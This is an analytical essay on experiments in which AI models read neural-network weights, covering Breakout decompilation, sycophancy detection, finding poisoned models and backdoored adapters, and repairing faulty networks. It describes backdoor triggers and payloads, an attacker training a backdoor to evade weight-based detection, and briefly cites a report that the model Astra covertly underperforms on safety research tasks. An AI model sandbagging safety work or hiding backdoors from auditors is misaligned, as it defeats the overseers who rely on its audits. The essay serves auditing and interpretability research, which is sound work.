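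Copying heads are also unusual because a formula can identify them. Kundu asked Claude to label all 24 heads in each model, but he graded only the lists of copying and previous-token heads, so the other labels are untested. Many heads in large models do things that nobody would think to look for. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found one that suppresses attention between related entities, such as a country and its cities. The 2021 framework supplies matrices that might show such a pattern, but it has no score for finding that head.

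## Translating a network's weights back into code

A correct list of copying heads leaves most of a transformer unexplained. Goworek and colleagues set a stricter test that required explaining a whole network. They asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn a Breakout network into a Python program, then checked whether each program chose the same moves as the network. Both programs matched it in all 49,189 game states tested. But the network was unusual because Astra had written it from scratch and it had never been trained.

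### The network that Astra wrote

The fifth MIT experiment used MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of Breakout and a network whose weights were all zero. Astra had to fill in the weights in a single reply, without using tools or seeing the network play. The board has 10×10 cells with six channels each, which makes 600 inputs. With two hidden layers of 32 units each and six actions, the network has 20,486 weights.

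Maier reports that it averaged 517.4 points over 1,000 games. The MIT team also trained a network of the same design for 500 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and that network averaged 25.3 points. The comparison probably makes Astra's result look better than it is, since other researchers have reported 679 points for a well-tuned PPO network, though they may have counted the score differently.

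Astra doesn't seem to have copied the weights from memory. Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks that play two altered versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Those networks averaged 515 points, while Astra's network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. The network uses six of the 32 units in its first layer, and the other 26 account for 15,600 of the zeros.

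### How a rule becomes weights

Astra's plan was to find the column where the ball will land and move the paddle there. Suppose the ball moves one column sideways for every row it falls and turns straight back at the walls. If it is in column 7, moving right, with four rows to fall, it passes through columns 8, 9 and 8 and lands in column 7. Every cell of the board has its own weight, so a hidden unit can have a weight of 7, the landing column, on the ball's current cell in the ball channel and a weight of −4 on the paddle's cell in column 4. Its total is 7 − 4 = 3, which means the paddle should go three columns to the right. Whoever wrote the weights worked out the bounce for each cell beforehand, so the unit doesn't have to calculate it.

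The same ball moving left would land in column 3, so the paddle should move one column left. The network therefore needs the ball's direction, which it can get by comparing the ball's current and previous columns.

### What the two readers recovered

For the translation, each model worked in a separate folder with the weights, the architecture, and the game's original description and source code. It could analyse the weights in Python, but was told not to simulate the game or run the network, or any single layer, on an input. These limits were only instructions, but another agent later checked that neither model had broken them. Opus took about six minutes and 37,000 tokens, and Astra about four minutes and 9,000 tokens.

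They found the same mechanism, which also matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the network:

1. Two first-layer units track which way the ball is moving.
2. The other four predict the column where the ball will land, including any bounces off the walls.
3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

Neither model found any connection to the bricks. The network can do without one because it chooses again at every step. When the ball hits a brick and turns back, the next board shows its new direction, and the predicted column changes accordingly.

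Astra gave the second-layer units very large incoming weights, from 200 to 1,000, and this makes them behave like switches. Take a unit that should be on only if the ball is moving right and will land to the right of the paddle. Let each fact arrive as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, with a weight of 400 on both and a bias of −600:

total = 400 × (moving right) + 400 × (landing to the right) − 600

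The total is 200 when both facts are true, −200 when only one is, and −600 when neither is. Many game-playing networks then apply the tanh function, which squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1. At 200 or −200 it has long since levelled off, so the unit has only two possible outputs, and a programmer could replace it with an "if" statement. Weights of 3 and a bias of −4.5 express the same rule less cleanly:

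| Facts that are true | Total with weights of 400 | Output | Total with weights of 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.905 |
| One | −200 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.905 |
| Neither | −600 | −1 | −4.5 | −0.9998 |

With the smaller weights, "off" has two slightly different values, and an "if" statement doesn't capture the difference. Goworek and colleagues found a similar contrast between two real networks. Opus 5.5 wrote its own Breakout network with decision weights of 3 and −3. The rules recovered from it are exact only for boards that can occur in a game, whereas those recovered from Astra's network are also exact for impossible boards.

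### What 49,189 matches are worth

Matching every move is a demanding standard. A program that agreed with the network 99% of the time would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves without a disagreement, and a single wrong move can lose the ball. The programs and the network also both averaged 502.9 points in the same 1,000-game test, but this adds little because players that always make the same moves will get the same score.

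The 49,189 test states must contain many repeats, because the network ignores the bricks and so responds identically to boards that differ only in their bricks. A ball on one of 100 cells, moving in one of four diagonal directions above a paddle in one of ten columns, allows only about 4,000 combinations. The states may well include nearly every situation the network can encounter, though, which would make the match close to a proof.

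A Python program could match the network every time by copying its 815 weights and repeating its arithmetic, so a perfect match doesn't require any understanding. The two translations count as explanations because they replace the weights with a few rules about the ball and the paddle, and because two models arrived at the same rules separately.

Both models could have taken a more worrying shortcut by writing down a sensible strategy and looking at the weights only to fill in details. They had the source code of Breakout, and any competent programmer would try moving the paddle to where the ball will land.

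### Missing rules and bad players

Two further experiments make that unlikely. In one, Goworek and colleagues told the models nothing about the game. Both models still wrote programs that gave the network's outputs on every possible board, and worked out that the 600 inputs form a 10×10 grid. Opus also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. The description had evidently been useful, though, because without it Astra's output rose from 9,000 to 21,000 tokens and Opus's from 37,000 to 46,000.

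In the other experiment, both models translated Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5, which score 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched these networks, including their mistakes, in every state tested. This is better evidence that the models read the weights than the match with Astra's strong network, because a reader who relied on knowing how to play Breakout would have written a program that plays much better than the network scoring 1, and so would have failed the test. Both models reported what the weights do even when it made no sense as a way to play, whereas Claude fell back on the dataset it knew best when it read the satellite-image classifier.

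Reading such a network also seems no harder than writing one. GPT-5.6 Sol's own Breakout networks average about 31 points, yet its translation of Astra's network matched the original in every state.

### Why trained networks are different

All the networks in these experiments were written by language models. Trained ones look very different:

| Breakout network | Weights that are not zero | Median size of those weights | Largest weight |
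|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

An input to Astra's network has at most 192 routes to an action instead of 1,024, because only six units in the first layer work, and each zero weight in later layers removes more routes. Large weights also help because they make a unit either on or off, which can be described in a sentence. A trained unit usually has many small weights, takes a range of values, and may contribute a little to several functions, so an exact description of it could be as long as the list of its weights.

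Astra's and Opus's networks also follow similar plans, although they are wired differently, so each model was looking for the sort of design it would have chosen itself. Maier warns that turning a hand-designed program into weights is not evidence of understanding trained weights. The same warning applies to translating hand-designed weights back into code.

The little evidence on trained game networks supports the same conclusion, but it is ambiguous. In the Whac-A-Mole network, Astra found the layout but misread the action that whacks the moles. It had no Python for that task, so the failure might come from the amount of arithmetic rather than the kind of network. Goworek and colleagues already have the network they need to distinguish between these explanations. They could let Astra analyse the Whac-A-Mole weights in Python and ask it for a program.

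Some tasks may not have a short program to recover. A few rules are enough for Breakout, but nobody has a comparably short rule for telling a handwritten 4 from a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without tools. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% correct. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and training the same network gets 96.7%. The hardest part to translate into code would be whatever the trained network has learned beyond those averages.

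Written networks can do better on digits when the writer gets feedback. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write a network of 5,994 weights and revise it up to 50 times. After each attempt, Claude was shown the network's accuracy and a table of its mistakes. Three runs ended between 88% and 91% accuracy. Claude started from hand-drawn templates of the digits, and in the best run it later added detectors for loops and corners. From step 31 it rebuilt the final layer using measurements it had made on the training images. Those later weights come partly from data, as a trained network's do, but the code that produced them was recorded. Translating them back into code would be a harder exercise than Breakout, and the result could still be checked against the original code.

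### Tracr and networks with known answers

The idea of testing interpretability on purpose-built networks predates Astra. Nobody knows a trained transformer's true mechanism in advance, so nobody can be sure that an explanation of it is right. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a compiler, a program that here translates code into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can then compare an explanation of the weights with the original code.

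The code has to be in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, which is a job for an MLP. Another selects certain positions and averages their values, which is a job for an attention head. One of the team's examples calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it takes two steps:

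- an MLP marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1
- an attention head averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2

The compiled model keeps a vector of 14 numbers for each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark, and one holds the fraction.

Tracr reserves separate space in the vector for every variable, so nothing overlaps. This makes its models easy to read but unrealistic, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to make the models more natural by training a step that compresses the vector into fewer numbers. Compression removed unnecessary variables and made the less important ones overlap.

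Machines could decompile tidy, compiled weights well before Astra. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model on pairs of compiled weights and RASP programs. It reproduced the original code exactly in more than 30% of test cases, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. Astra and Opus needed no such training, which is a real advance, but the earlier result shows that compiled weights are comparatively easy to decompile.

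Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models could extend what Tracr offers, because they can cover more varied tasks and come with a description of each unit, but add that someone would still have to show that such networks are relevant to trained ones. Another approach is to disguise the compiled networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes converting Tracr models into transformers whose weights have the same distribution as trained weights. It also lists two collections of RASP programs, with 121 and 86 entries, that could be used as source material. If Astra could translate the plain version of a model but not the disguised one, its success would depend largely on the sparse layout.

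### Testing a translation of trained weights

Researchers have turned some trained networks into code, though with methods that do more than read the weights. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The method expresses that memory as whole numbers, works out how each input changes it, and searches for a formula that fits. It produced correct Python for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks.

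In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite a whole transformer as a program in a version of RASP. This program gives the same outputs as the model if the model's normalisation steps can be replaced by simpler linear ones, but it is too long to explain the model, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. So they remove the parts that hardly affect the model's predictions and, where they can, replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "find the same character". They accept the resulting program if it matches the original model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

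This worked on many small models that can handle longer inputs than they saw in training. The recovered programs included one that counts brackets and one that copies text with induction heads. It didn't work on models that fail on longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these models rely on more tangled mechanisms. So when the translation of a trained network fails, the reader may have missed a short program, or there may have been none to find.

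Testing Astra on the models that Huang and colleagues did decompile could avoid this problem. They recovered a short program for each trained network by running the network. Astra could get only the weights, with Python but no forward passes, and graders could compare its program with the known one.

Unlike the Breakout test, a test with scores below 100% would need a baseline. If Astra's program matched 90% of a trained network's outputs, the value of that result would depend on how often a program written from the task description alone would match them. Networks that behave oddly, like the bad Breakout players, would make better tests because a sensible guess would get their outputs wrong. The graders would also have to limit the program's length, or Astra could paste in the weights.

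## Finding hidden traits from weights

Astra translated the Breakout network into code, but an auditor can't check a large language model that way, because no short program reproduces one. The auditor can still ask the narrower question of whether the model has a trait that its users would want to know about. Goworek and colleagues note that this is the first use the MIT post suggests for weight reading, under the name "auditing without evaluation". In the tests so far, Astra has sometimes picked the suspicious model out of a pair, but has never worked out what was wrong with that model.

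### The sycophancy test

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, and asked which one was sycophantic, meaning inclined to defer to users even when they are wrong. Astra could analyse the weights in Python but could not run either model. It failed in all four attempts.

The MIT team then let Astra choose up to 16 texts and see each model's attention patterns on them, though Honnibal notes that it still couldn't see what the models wrote. This time it was right about all three pairs. Maier points out that a guesser would do that one time in eight, so the score means little by itself. The contrast with the four earlier failures is better evidence. If the attention patterns had made no difference, the three successes could have fallen anywhere among the seven attempts, and all three would have been in the second group only one time in 35.

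An attention pattern is a table showing what share of its attention a head gives to each earlier position in a text. Suppose a user writes "Is a whale a fish? I'm sure it is." When the answer begins, a head in one model might give 30% of its attention to "I'm sure it is", while the same head in the other model gives 5%. Astra could also compare each model's patterns with and without the user's opinion.

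Getting these shares requires running the model, because a head's scores depend on the vector at each position as well as on the weights, and in the later layers those vectors depend on what the earlier layers did with that particular text. The three successes therefore rest on behavioural evidence, and the sycophancy test provides no example of Astra recognising the trait from weights. Even the attention patterns are incomplete evidence, because a model might attend closely to an opinion in order to contradict it.

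Astra's failure doesn't mean that sycophancy leaves no trace in weights. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, traced it to the strongest pattern in a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. Weakening that pattern made the model less sycophantic, and strengthening it did the opposite. Those models had between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, so the result may not hold for Gemma 3 270M. Another method, from a post called *steering language models with weight arithmetic*, trains one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracts:

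direction = (*W*₊ − *W*) − (*W*₋ − *W*) = *W*₊ − *W*₋

Here *W* is the original model, *W*₊ is a copy trained to have the trait, and *W*₋ is a copy trained to have its opposite. Changes common to both rounds of training cancel out, so what remains should mostly concern the trait. The post offers preliminary evidence that such directions can reveal a bad trait as it develops in training, without the need for a prompt that brings it out. But an auditor must first know which trait to look for and train models that have it.

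### Poisoned models and malicious adapters

A poisoned model has been trained on data that someone tampered with. The usual aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calls the phrase the trigger and the misbehaviour the payload. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, auditors would like a method that doesn't depend on guessing it.

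Goworek and colleagues tested Astra on two pairs of language models with 190 million weights each. In each pair, one model was clean and the other was poisoned, meaning it had learned to write gibberish whenever its input contained the keyword "SUDO" in angle brackets. For the first pair, the team mixed poisoned examples in throughout training. For the second, they made the poisoned model by training the clean one a little further on poisoned examples. Astra could read and write files but had no Python. The team told it that one of the two models was poisoned and asked which.

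The Turing team also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves without changing its original weights. An adapter usually stores each change as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, these might be 1,024 × 8 and 8 × 1,024, which together hold 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. The team trained four adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Of the two harmless ones, one makes the model explain everything as if to a child, and the other makes it gloomy and reluctant, like Marvin the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The two malicious ones make it always lie or try to run a scam. Astra got the base model, one harmless adapter and one malicious adapter, and had to pick the malicious one. In a last test, the malicious adapter had a backdoor that made the model insert harmful links or refuse all requests.

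| Test | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B | Chance that a guesser would match Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 | 17% |
| Adapter that lies or scams | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | At chance | 73% |

The Qwen counts exclude runs that hit a 300-turn limit, four on the first test and 11 on the second. Qwen's 23 out of 28 on the first test is still far better than guessing, so a model that can run on a laptop was able to do that test. The Turing team say Astra's 7 out of 10 is not good evidence that it did better than chance. On the adapters with a backdoor, Astra scored 13 out of 32 at one reasoning effort setting and 17 out of 32 at a higher one.

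The last column overstates Astra's result because it treats every run as an independent case. All ten runs of the first test used the same two models, so a reader who always suspected the same one, for a reason unrelated to the poison, would have an even chance of scoring ten or zero. Astra's result is more convincing than that because the evidence it gave was connected to the poison.

The adapter result is weaker. Two harmless adapters and two malicious ones make only four possible pairs, so the 32 runs repeat those four. Suppose a rule ranked the adapters by some irrelevant property, such as size, and always called the larger one malicious. The two malicious adapters can occupy any two of the four places in that ranking, which gives six possibilities. The rule gets all four pairs right in one of them and three right in another, so it has a one in three chance of getting at least three pairs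 right. Astra's score of 23 out of 32 is just under three in four. Goworek and colleagues take this score as evidence that Astra can do the task. It is good evidence that Astra can tell the adapters apart, but showing that it can recognise malice would take many more adapters.

### The traces Astra relied on

Astra gave the same reason in all ten runs on the model poisoned throughout training. A tokeniser's vocabulary includes spare tokens that rarely occur in normal text. The input embeddings for a handful of these still looked like random starting values in the clean model, but training had changed them in the poisoned model.

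This happens for the same reason that the paddle was visible in Breakout, which is that training doesn't change the weights of unused inputs. The poisoned examples contained gibberish drawn from the whole vocabulary, including spare tokens, so the poisoned model was trained on tokens that the clean model never received. Astra correctly identified this difference and concluded that the spare tokens were the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues explain that they probably came from the payload.

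Finding this trace doesn't require a language model. Suppose that each embedding has 768 numbers and that training starts them at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. An untouched embedding then has a length of about

0.02 × √768 ≈ 0.55

and chance moves that length by only about 0.014 either way. A spare token whose embedding has a length of 0.8 would be some 17 standard deviations out. A short script could check every spare token in both models and report which model has more that have moved. Goworek and colleagues don't report trying one, but it would almost certainly have matched Astra's ten out of ten. Astra's contribution was to think of looking there without being told to, and to do so by reading files.

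For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text, and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early. The payload actually makes the model continue with gibberish. A script could do better by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. Khilar describes an earlier method, for the language model BERT, that measures how far each word's embedding moved in later training and divides that distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1.

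Subtracting one model's weights from the other's might expose the keyword in the Turing models too, but it wouldn't show which model came later, because the difference has the same size in either order. Astra had to identify the later version and rarely could. This difficulty is partly a quirk of the test, since someone auditing a modified model usually knows which model it came from.

Astra mainly observed that the harmless adapters tend to be largest in the later attention layers, which a script could also measure. The experiment had only two harmless adapters, Marvin and the one that talks to children, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for harmless adapters in general.

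### Right model, wrong explanation

In its best result, therefore, Astra reached the correct verdict but explained the model wrongly. An auditor who believed the explanation would type the spare tokens into the poisoned model, probably see nothing alarming, and might well declare it safe. Astra could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If a developer used some spare tokens to mark the turns in a conversation, legitimate training would change their embeddings, and by the same reasoning Astra would judge a harmless model to be poisoned.

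Training a model to read weights doesn't remove the problem. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model trained to detect backdoors in small networks, and reports that the model picks up statistical correlates of a backdoor instead of the mechanism. When the backdoor took a different route through the network, the model ranked a poisoned network above a clean one only 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

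Khilar's test gets further than Astra did, using fairly simple arithmetic. The models in the experiments answer questions about capital cities, and the hidden trait is a kind of sycophancy. After the words "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The test subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token.

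Those raw measurements are nearly useless, because any further training of the same model amplifies much the same tokens. In two harmless models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in several clean models:

*z* = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "answer" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is 0.5, which is normal. If "ledger" scores only 3 but averages 1 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 10. In the actual experiment, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two families of models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

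The comparison with Astra isn't quite fair, because Khilar could use code and had the original model and at least five clean relatives of the suspect. Nobody has run this test on the Turing models, which are smaller and which the team poisoned differently. Still, Astra also had the original model in the adapter tests, and in 64 runs on adapters with a backdoor, it never named a keyword or described what the backdoor did. Goworek and colleagues mention reports of agents doing better at similar audits, either with Python or on much smaller networks.

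A test can name a backdoor's trigger correctly without explaining how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every weight that the test had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The test had found a reliable sign of the trigger in weights that the backdoor didn't depend on.

### What a verdict would be worth

In the Turing tests, Astra could rely on one model in every pair being malicious. A real auditor examines one model at a time, and most models are probably harmless. The probability that a flagged model is malicious then depends on three rates: the share *p* of models that are malicious, the share *d* of malicious models that the test detects, and the share *f* of harmless models that it flags by mistake.

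chance that a flagged model is malicious = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The rates in this table are all assumptions, as is the figure of 100 malicious models out of 10,000. The 72% in the first row comes from Astra's score of 23 out of 32, and Astra is assumed to be wrong about harmless models as often as about malicious ones. If anything, this is generous to Astra, because comparing two models is easier than judging one alone.

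| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Models flagged | Flagged models that are malicious | Cleared models that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 28% | 2,844 | 2.5% | 0.39% |
| 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 95% | 1% | 194 | 49% | 0.05% |

In the first row, the test flags 72 of the 100 malicious models and 2,772 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A warning raises the chance that a model is malicious from 1% to 2.5%, so about 39 in 40 warnings are false. If half of all models were malicious, as in the Turing tests, 72% of the same test's warnings would be correct. Even with the excellent test in the last row, about half of the warnings are false.

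Astra's false-alarm rate is unknown because no test gave it two clean models and let it answer "neither". Khilar did check six clean models and had two false alarms, or none after adjusting for differences in how much training had changed each model. Six models are too few to show that a false-alarm rate is low, because a test that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still make no mistakes on six of them one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

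False alarms are less of a problem when the warning includes something to check. An auditor who is given the word "ledger" can try phrases containing it and, by Khilar's estimate, confirm the backdoor within minutes. The auditor could check 2,844 flagged models that way and keep only those that misbehave. A warning that a model looks strangely trained gives the auditor nothing so specific to try, and the leads Astra did offer were wrong. Its warnings could at most help an auditor decide which models to examine first by other means, such as watching them run. *Watch the Weights* describes one such method, which finds the main directions in a weight difference and then monitors activity along them. It stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%.

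A clean verdict from Astra is even weaker evidence. In the first row of the table, it lowers the chance that a model is malicious from 1% to 0.39%. For adapters with a backdoor, where Astra did no better than guessing, it wouldn't lower the chance at all. There is also some evidence, discussed in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Astra sometimes doesn't try its best at such work.

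Numerical tests can also miss hidden traits. The method in *svd on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the strongest pattern in each weight difference. It succeeded in 85–98% of attempts on models that had learned a trait from synthetic documents, but in only 18–38%, close to the baseline, on models that had learned from transcripts. Larger models may also be harder to test. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on models with 1.5 billion weights but ranked only 65% of pairs correctly on models with 7 billion.

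All of these figures assume an attacker who isn't trying to fool the auditor. Khilar also simulated one who is, by adding the test's score to the training objective as a penalty, so that training removed the trace while it installed the backdoor. The test then failed on every model, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs certain kinds of network directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights. An attacker who can only poison the training data may have less freedom. Khilar cites an argument that an auditor with the weights could, in principle, reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from examples.

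## Repairs as a test of the diagnosis

Astra only had to give a verdict in the auditing tests, but in two of the MIT experiments it had to act on its explanation by changing a faulty network until the network worked. A change that has the predicted effect supports the explanation, but a change based on a wrong diagnosis can also work.

Suppose the two-input paddle network has a stray bias of 2 on its "right" output. One reader finds and removes the bias. Another decides that hidden unit 2, which drives the paddle left, is too weak, so they triple its weight into the "left" output. The table lists the "right" output, the "left" output, and the move, in that order.

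| Position of the ball | Faulty network | Bias removed | Weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns to the left | 2 and 2, tie | 0 and 2, left | 2 and 6, left |
| One column to the left | 2 and 1, right | 0 and 1, left | 2 and 3, left |
| Directly above | 2 and 0, right | 0 and 0, tie | 2 and 0, right |
| One column to the right | 3 and 0, right | 1 and 0, right | 3 and 0, right |

Both repairs send the paddle the correct way whenever the ball is to one side, so both would raise the score, even though the second reader is wrong about the cause. The repairs behave differently only when the ball is directly above the paddle. A better score therefore supports a diagnosis only if rival diagnoses wouldn't have led to the same improvement.

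A reader who can test many changes may not need a diagnosis to find a repair. If one edit in 20 happens to help, a reader who tries 28 edits has a 76% chance of finding at least one that helps (1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76).

### The car that needed a run-up

Astra could not do that kind of search in the first repair, because it had no tools and only one try. The network was a policy for Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, and it had to get a car over a red strip to a blue box. The car needs to back up before it drives at a ramp, and the trained policy never got it across in 256 episodes. Astra received the policy's 171,664 weights as text, along with a recording of one failed episode. It changed 3.5% of the weights, and Maier reports that the edited policy succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

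Takehi and colleagues show that after Astra's edit, the car reverses before jumping the strip. This suggests Astra's diagnosis was that the policy never takes a run-up. A random change to thousands of weights would almost certainly not produce this behaviour, and Astra couldn't try several edits and keep the best. It must therefore have inferred enough about the network to connect something in the car's situation to the controls.

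It is less clear how much Astra knew about the *trained* weights. The car needs a run-up because of the car and the ramp, so Astra could have inferred this from the recording of the failure without reading the weights. The edit was also large. It changed about 6,000 weights (3.5%), while the complete Breakout network that Astra wrote from scratch has only 815 nonzero weights. An edit of that size could have added a new rule, "reverse first, then drive", on top of the existing policy. Astra would still have had to find where to attach the rule, but it could have done so without explaining most of the old policy.

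Running the edited policy on other levels would help distinguish these possibilities. An edit that frees a reversing skill the policy already had should do little harm elsewhere, but a rule written for this one ramp might well make the car reverse where it shouldn't. The 1,024 successes all come from the same task, so they show that the edit is reliable on that task but don't help settle which explanation is right. Maier rightly calls the measurement solid and adds that it covers one task and one edit.

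### How Astra traced Qwen's loops

The second repair was on a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Astra could run. In its thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Astra had some help in noticing this. Qwen's own documentation warns of it, and Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, point out that the MIT prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, though not how to fix it. From the logs, Barry reconstructs most of what Astra did next:

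1. It ran the model on practice problems and inspected the answers. Of the first 96, 85 reached the limit.
2. It wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasons productively, and the other is a looping version of the same reasoning.
3. It ran all eight through the model and recorded the vector for every token at one layer. It averaged the vectors over the looping texts, did the same for the productive ones, and subtracted. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the loop direction, *u*.
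4. It looked for components that add *u* to the vector, and settled on the MLPs in layers 15 and 19.
5. It changed the weights of those MLPs so that they would stop adding *u*, and ran more practice problems to see whether the loops stopped.

The last step depends on how an MLP produces its output. Each of its 3,584 hidden units has a column of 1,024 output weights. The MLP multiplies each column *w*ⱼ by the unit's activation *h*ⱼ and adds the results to the vector:

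output = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*₃₅₈₄*w*₃₅₈₄

The dot product *u* · *w*ⱼ measures how much of column *j* points along the loop direction. Astra subtracted a multiple α of that part:

new *w*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ − α (*u* · *w*ⱼ) *u*

In a two-dimensional example, *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and the column is (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 1, the column becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with *u* is zero, so this unit no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6, the column becomes (−5.2, −8.6) and the dot product is −10, so the unit pushes the model away from looping five times as strongly as it originally pushed towards it.

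In its final edit, Astra used α = 6 on the 64 columns that added the most *u* on looping text in each of the two layers, for a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive page that runs both versions of the model in a browser, gives the same two of the model's 24 layers and the same number of weights.

The MIT team also tried lower limits on the number of requests to run the model, with one attempt at each limit. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

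| Requests allowed | MATH-500 score | MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 93.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 87.2% | 49.0% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 86.4% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 62.3% |

Astra had all the weights in all three attempts, but the number of times it could run the model varied. Only the attempt with the highest limit led to an edit that stopped most of the maths loops. If the fault had been plain from the weights, ten requests should have been enough to confirm it. But Astra made only one attempt at each limit, so the large improvement may be partly due to luck, and nobody knows what a second attempt with 50 requests would produce.

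### How much was trial and error

Finding *u* took 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and the value of α took about eight hours and 28 requests, by Barry's count. Astra tested each version on a fresh batch of practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| The *u* part removed from all columns (α = 1) | 33% |
| Twice the *u* part subtracted from all columns (α = 2) | 43% |
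| Three times the *u* part subtracted from all columns (α = 3) | 48% |
| A random direction instead of *u* | 12.5% |
| Six times the *u* part subtracted from 64 columns per layer (α = 6) | 55% |

The second row is the cleanest test of the diagnosis. If these MLPs help to cause the loops by adding *u*, then removing only that part should stop some of the loops. Removing it raised accuracy from 9% to 33%. The random direction is a sensible control because it shows that not every change to these layers improves the model. A stricter control would also match the size of the change, since a random direction may account for very little of what the columns add, and removing it would then hardly alter the model.

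The later rows are weaker evidence about the cause. When α is above 1, the edit not only removes the columns' push towards loops but reverses it, which could reduce looping even if the loops began elsewhere in the model. The final edit is therefore stronger evidence that *u* affects looping than that these 128 columns caused it.

The fresh batches also make small differences hard to interpret. If each batch had 96 answers, like Astra's first practice run, chance alone would often produce a gap about as large as the one between 48% and 55%. The rise from 9% to 33% is far too large to be explained by chance.

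Barry shows that the eight-hour search didn't need a language model. The whole edit to a layer adds some amount of *u* to the vector at each token, and that amount is *v* · *h*, where *h* holds the activations of the hidden units and *v* has one number for each column. He collected tokens from deep inside Qwen's loops and others from well before a loop began, then asked a standard optimisation program for the *v* with the smallest total size that satisfies two conditions as nearly as possible:

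- on looping tokens, *v* · *h* ≤ −δ, so that the edit pushes away from looping by at least δ
- on productive tokens, |*v* · *h*| ≤ ε, so that it does almost nothing

This is a linear program, and each solution took about a minute.

| Version | Weights changed | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
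| Linear program, direction from a repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% |

For the last row, Barry didn't use Astra's texts either. He used a simple detector to mark the repetitive parts of Qwen's own answers and subtracted averages as Astra had done. He kept only Astra's recipe and choice of layers.

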